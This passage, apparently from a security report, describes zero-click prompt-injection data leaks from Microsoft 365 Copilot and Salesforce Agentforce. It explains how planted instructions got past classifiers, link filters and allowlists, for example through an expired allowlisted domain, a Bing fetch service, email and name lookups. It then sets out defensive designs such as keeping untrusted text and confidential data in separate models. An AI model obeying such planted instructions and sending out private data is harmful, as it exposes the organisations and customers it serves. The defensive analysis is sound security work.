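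Shim and colleagues excluded prompt injection from their tests, arguing that newer models increasingly resist it and that other tools can filter it. Lan and colleagues propose using labels against prompt injection too, but on untrusted text instead of private data. Software would mark everything that came from a web page and stop marked text from influencing the destination or content of a network request. They haven't built or tested this.

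### EchoLeak and later leaks from Copilot

Researchers have repeatedly found ways around egress controls in commercial products. The best-documented case is EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw mentioned earlier. An outsider could use it to extract a company's private data by sending one email to an employee, who didn't have to open it or click anything. Researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported the flaw to Microsoft.

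*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot already had three relevant controls: a classifier for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links from replies, and a content security policy. The classifier and the link filter both missed unfamiliar wording or formatting. The content security policy blocked unknown domains but permitted a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request, so data could reach an outsider through that service.

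Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral report that the company also began removing some links and images from outside content before Copilot reads it, and introduced options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Microsoft said it knew of no case where the flaw was used against customers.

In June 2026, Okemwa's *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (2026) reported a similar flaw, which exposed company files and login codes. In December, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) described three more attacks on Copilot that needed no click. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that one of them also sent data through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) adds that the data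 could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, and that Copilot's sandbox (an isolated area for running code) did not block outbound traffic as documented. Microsoft closed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November. Operators should therefore test even documented blocks by trying to send dummy data through them.

### Three gaps in Salesforce's controls

Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, shows how fixing one gap can leave others open. Its agents work with customer records, some of which come from forms that anyone can fill in on a company's website.

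In September 2025, researchers at Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw involving Salesforce's agents. Salesforce had a content security policy, but one domain on its list of allowed domains had expired. The researchers registered that domain and received the leaked data on their own server (Willison, 2025). Salesforce recovered the domain, corrected the list and added a second control, Trusted URLs, which stops agents from producing links to unlisted addresses (The Hacker News, 2025).

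Trusted URLs covered links, but an agent could also send email. *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, by the security company Adversa AI, cites a later demonstration, PipeLeak, in which data left by email without passing through the link control.

A third set of flaws, SalesBleed, bypassed the link control, which removes untrusted addresses. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how researchers at Zenity Labs used name lookups to extract company names, deal sizes and other sales data. They told Salesforce in June 2026, and it finished fixing the control on 18 August. Zenity published the details on 24 September.

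### Permitted destinations that outsiders can use

In EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and the leaks through Bing, the control allowed a destination because a trusted company ran it or had once owned it, but an outsider could still receive data there. An allowlist usually identifies the domain but not whose account or document will receive the data.

A company can hardly avoid trusting some addresses that strangers also use, because many useful services host content for everyone. Salesforce's documentation gives the address of Google Docs as an example of a trusted one. A company that adds it permits links to its own documents and to strangers' documents. A stranger may be able to collect data that way, depending on what the service records and shows to a document's owner, which the company may not know. Code-hosting sites have the same problem. In the PixelLeak case, agents published screenshots on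 GitHub, which a software company would find it hard to leave off its list.

The shop's proxy could use a narrower rule that permits only the courier's booking function, with the shop's own account, and rejects every other request to the same domain. For a storage service, it could permit only the shop's folders. Rules like these usually require the proxy to read the full request, not just the domain, and someone has to update them whenever the service changes.

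An operator should check the list regularly to remove domains that nobody uses, confirm that the expected company still owns the rest, and find out whether any of them will redirect a request or fetch another address on a visitor's behalf. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* warns that an address added for an agent is permitted throughout the company's Salesforce system.

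### Demonstrations and known thefts

Aim Security, Noma, Zenity and Cato were all demonstrating flaws, and none of the reports of EchoLeak, ReLeak or SalesBleed identifies a real victim. Coverage can blur the difference between a demonstration and an attack. The headline of Okemwa's article refers to "attackers", although researchers found the flaw. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an incident-database entry, describes flaws in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio as exploited in practice, but its text is AI-generated, and it credits the discovery to a security company, Capsule Security.

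The absence of known thefts is only moderate evidence that nobody exploited these flaws. Stolen data would have left in requests that resembled ordinary image loads or name lookups, and victims had little reason to look for them. Microsoft and Salesforce could search their own logs, but the public has to rely on what they report.

Known thefts of the same kind of data have used simpler methods. In June 2026, the market-research company Klue confirmed that an intruder had reached its customers' Salesforce data, including that of several security companies. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) attributes the theft to a breach of the systems that connected Klue to its customers' accounts. The intruder could use access the customers had already granted. A guard on Agentforce's output would not have detected the theft, because the data never passed through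 an agent.

### Insiders and encrypted traffic

DLP has a poor record against people who are determined to take data. It didn't stop the contractor who disclosed American tax records, and Cheng, Liu and Yao's review found that it can't identify encrypted or disguised leaks.

A proxy that decrypts web traffic can read a file that the browser encrypted for the journey, but not one that somebody encrypted before sending it. The operator can block every unreadable file, but this also blocks some legitimate ones. An allowlist still stops an encrypted copy from going to an unlisted server, but it doesn't help if the insider uses the company's own email or storage account, or photographs the screen.

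An AI agent is easier to contain than an employee in one respect, because it has no phone or USB stick and can send data only through the connections its software provides. An operator who lists all of those connections can in principle close or restrict each one. The Copilot and Agentforce cases show that a complete list is difficult to make, even for the companies that build the software.

### Keeping secrets and untrusted text apart

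*Compositional Threat Analysis* identifies three conditions that together make these thefts possible: untrusted text that can steer the agent, access to confidential data, and an unrestricted way to send data out. Zenity's researchers drew up a similar list. Removing any one condition stops the attack. Because it is so hard to block every way of sending data out, it is often safer to keep the model from holding confidential data and untrusted text at the same time.

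Marking untrusted text is not enough. Reddy and Gujral recommend putting tags around outside content and telling the model to ignore any commands inside them, but more than half of the attacks in Lan and colleagues' test succeeded against that combination.

The shop could use two models instead. One reads incoming email, has no access to records, and produces only an order number and one of five request types. The other can look up orders but receives only those two values, so a stranger's instructions never reach it. An email could still make the first model report the wrong order number or request type, so the application has to check that the sender is entitled to that order, and a member of staff should approve refunds. Any shared memory or log that carries the email's text to the second model would again expose it to a stranger's instructions.

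Separation makes the assistant less useful for some tasks. It could no longer compare a supplier's email with the shop's confidential contract, because one model would have to read both. The shop could run such tasks in a separate session with no outside connections and show staff the answer as plain text without links or images.

The customer-support chatbot has to read untrusted text, since every customer's message is untrusted. But if it can read only the logged-in customer's records, a customer who manipulates it will obtain only their own order history and any instructions in the system prompt.

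Accidental leaks such as PixelLeak would remain, because no untrusted text caused them.
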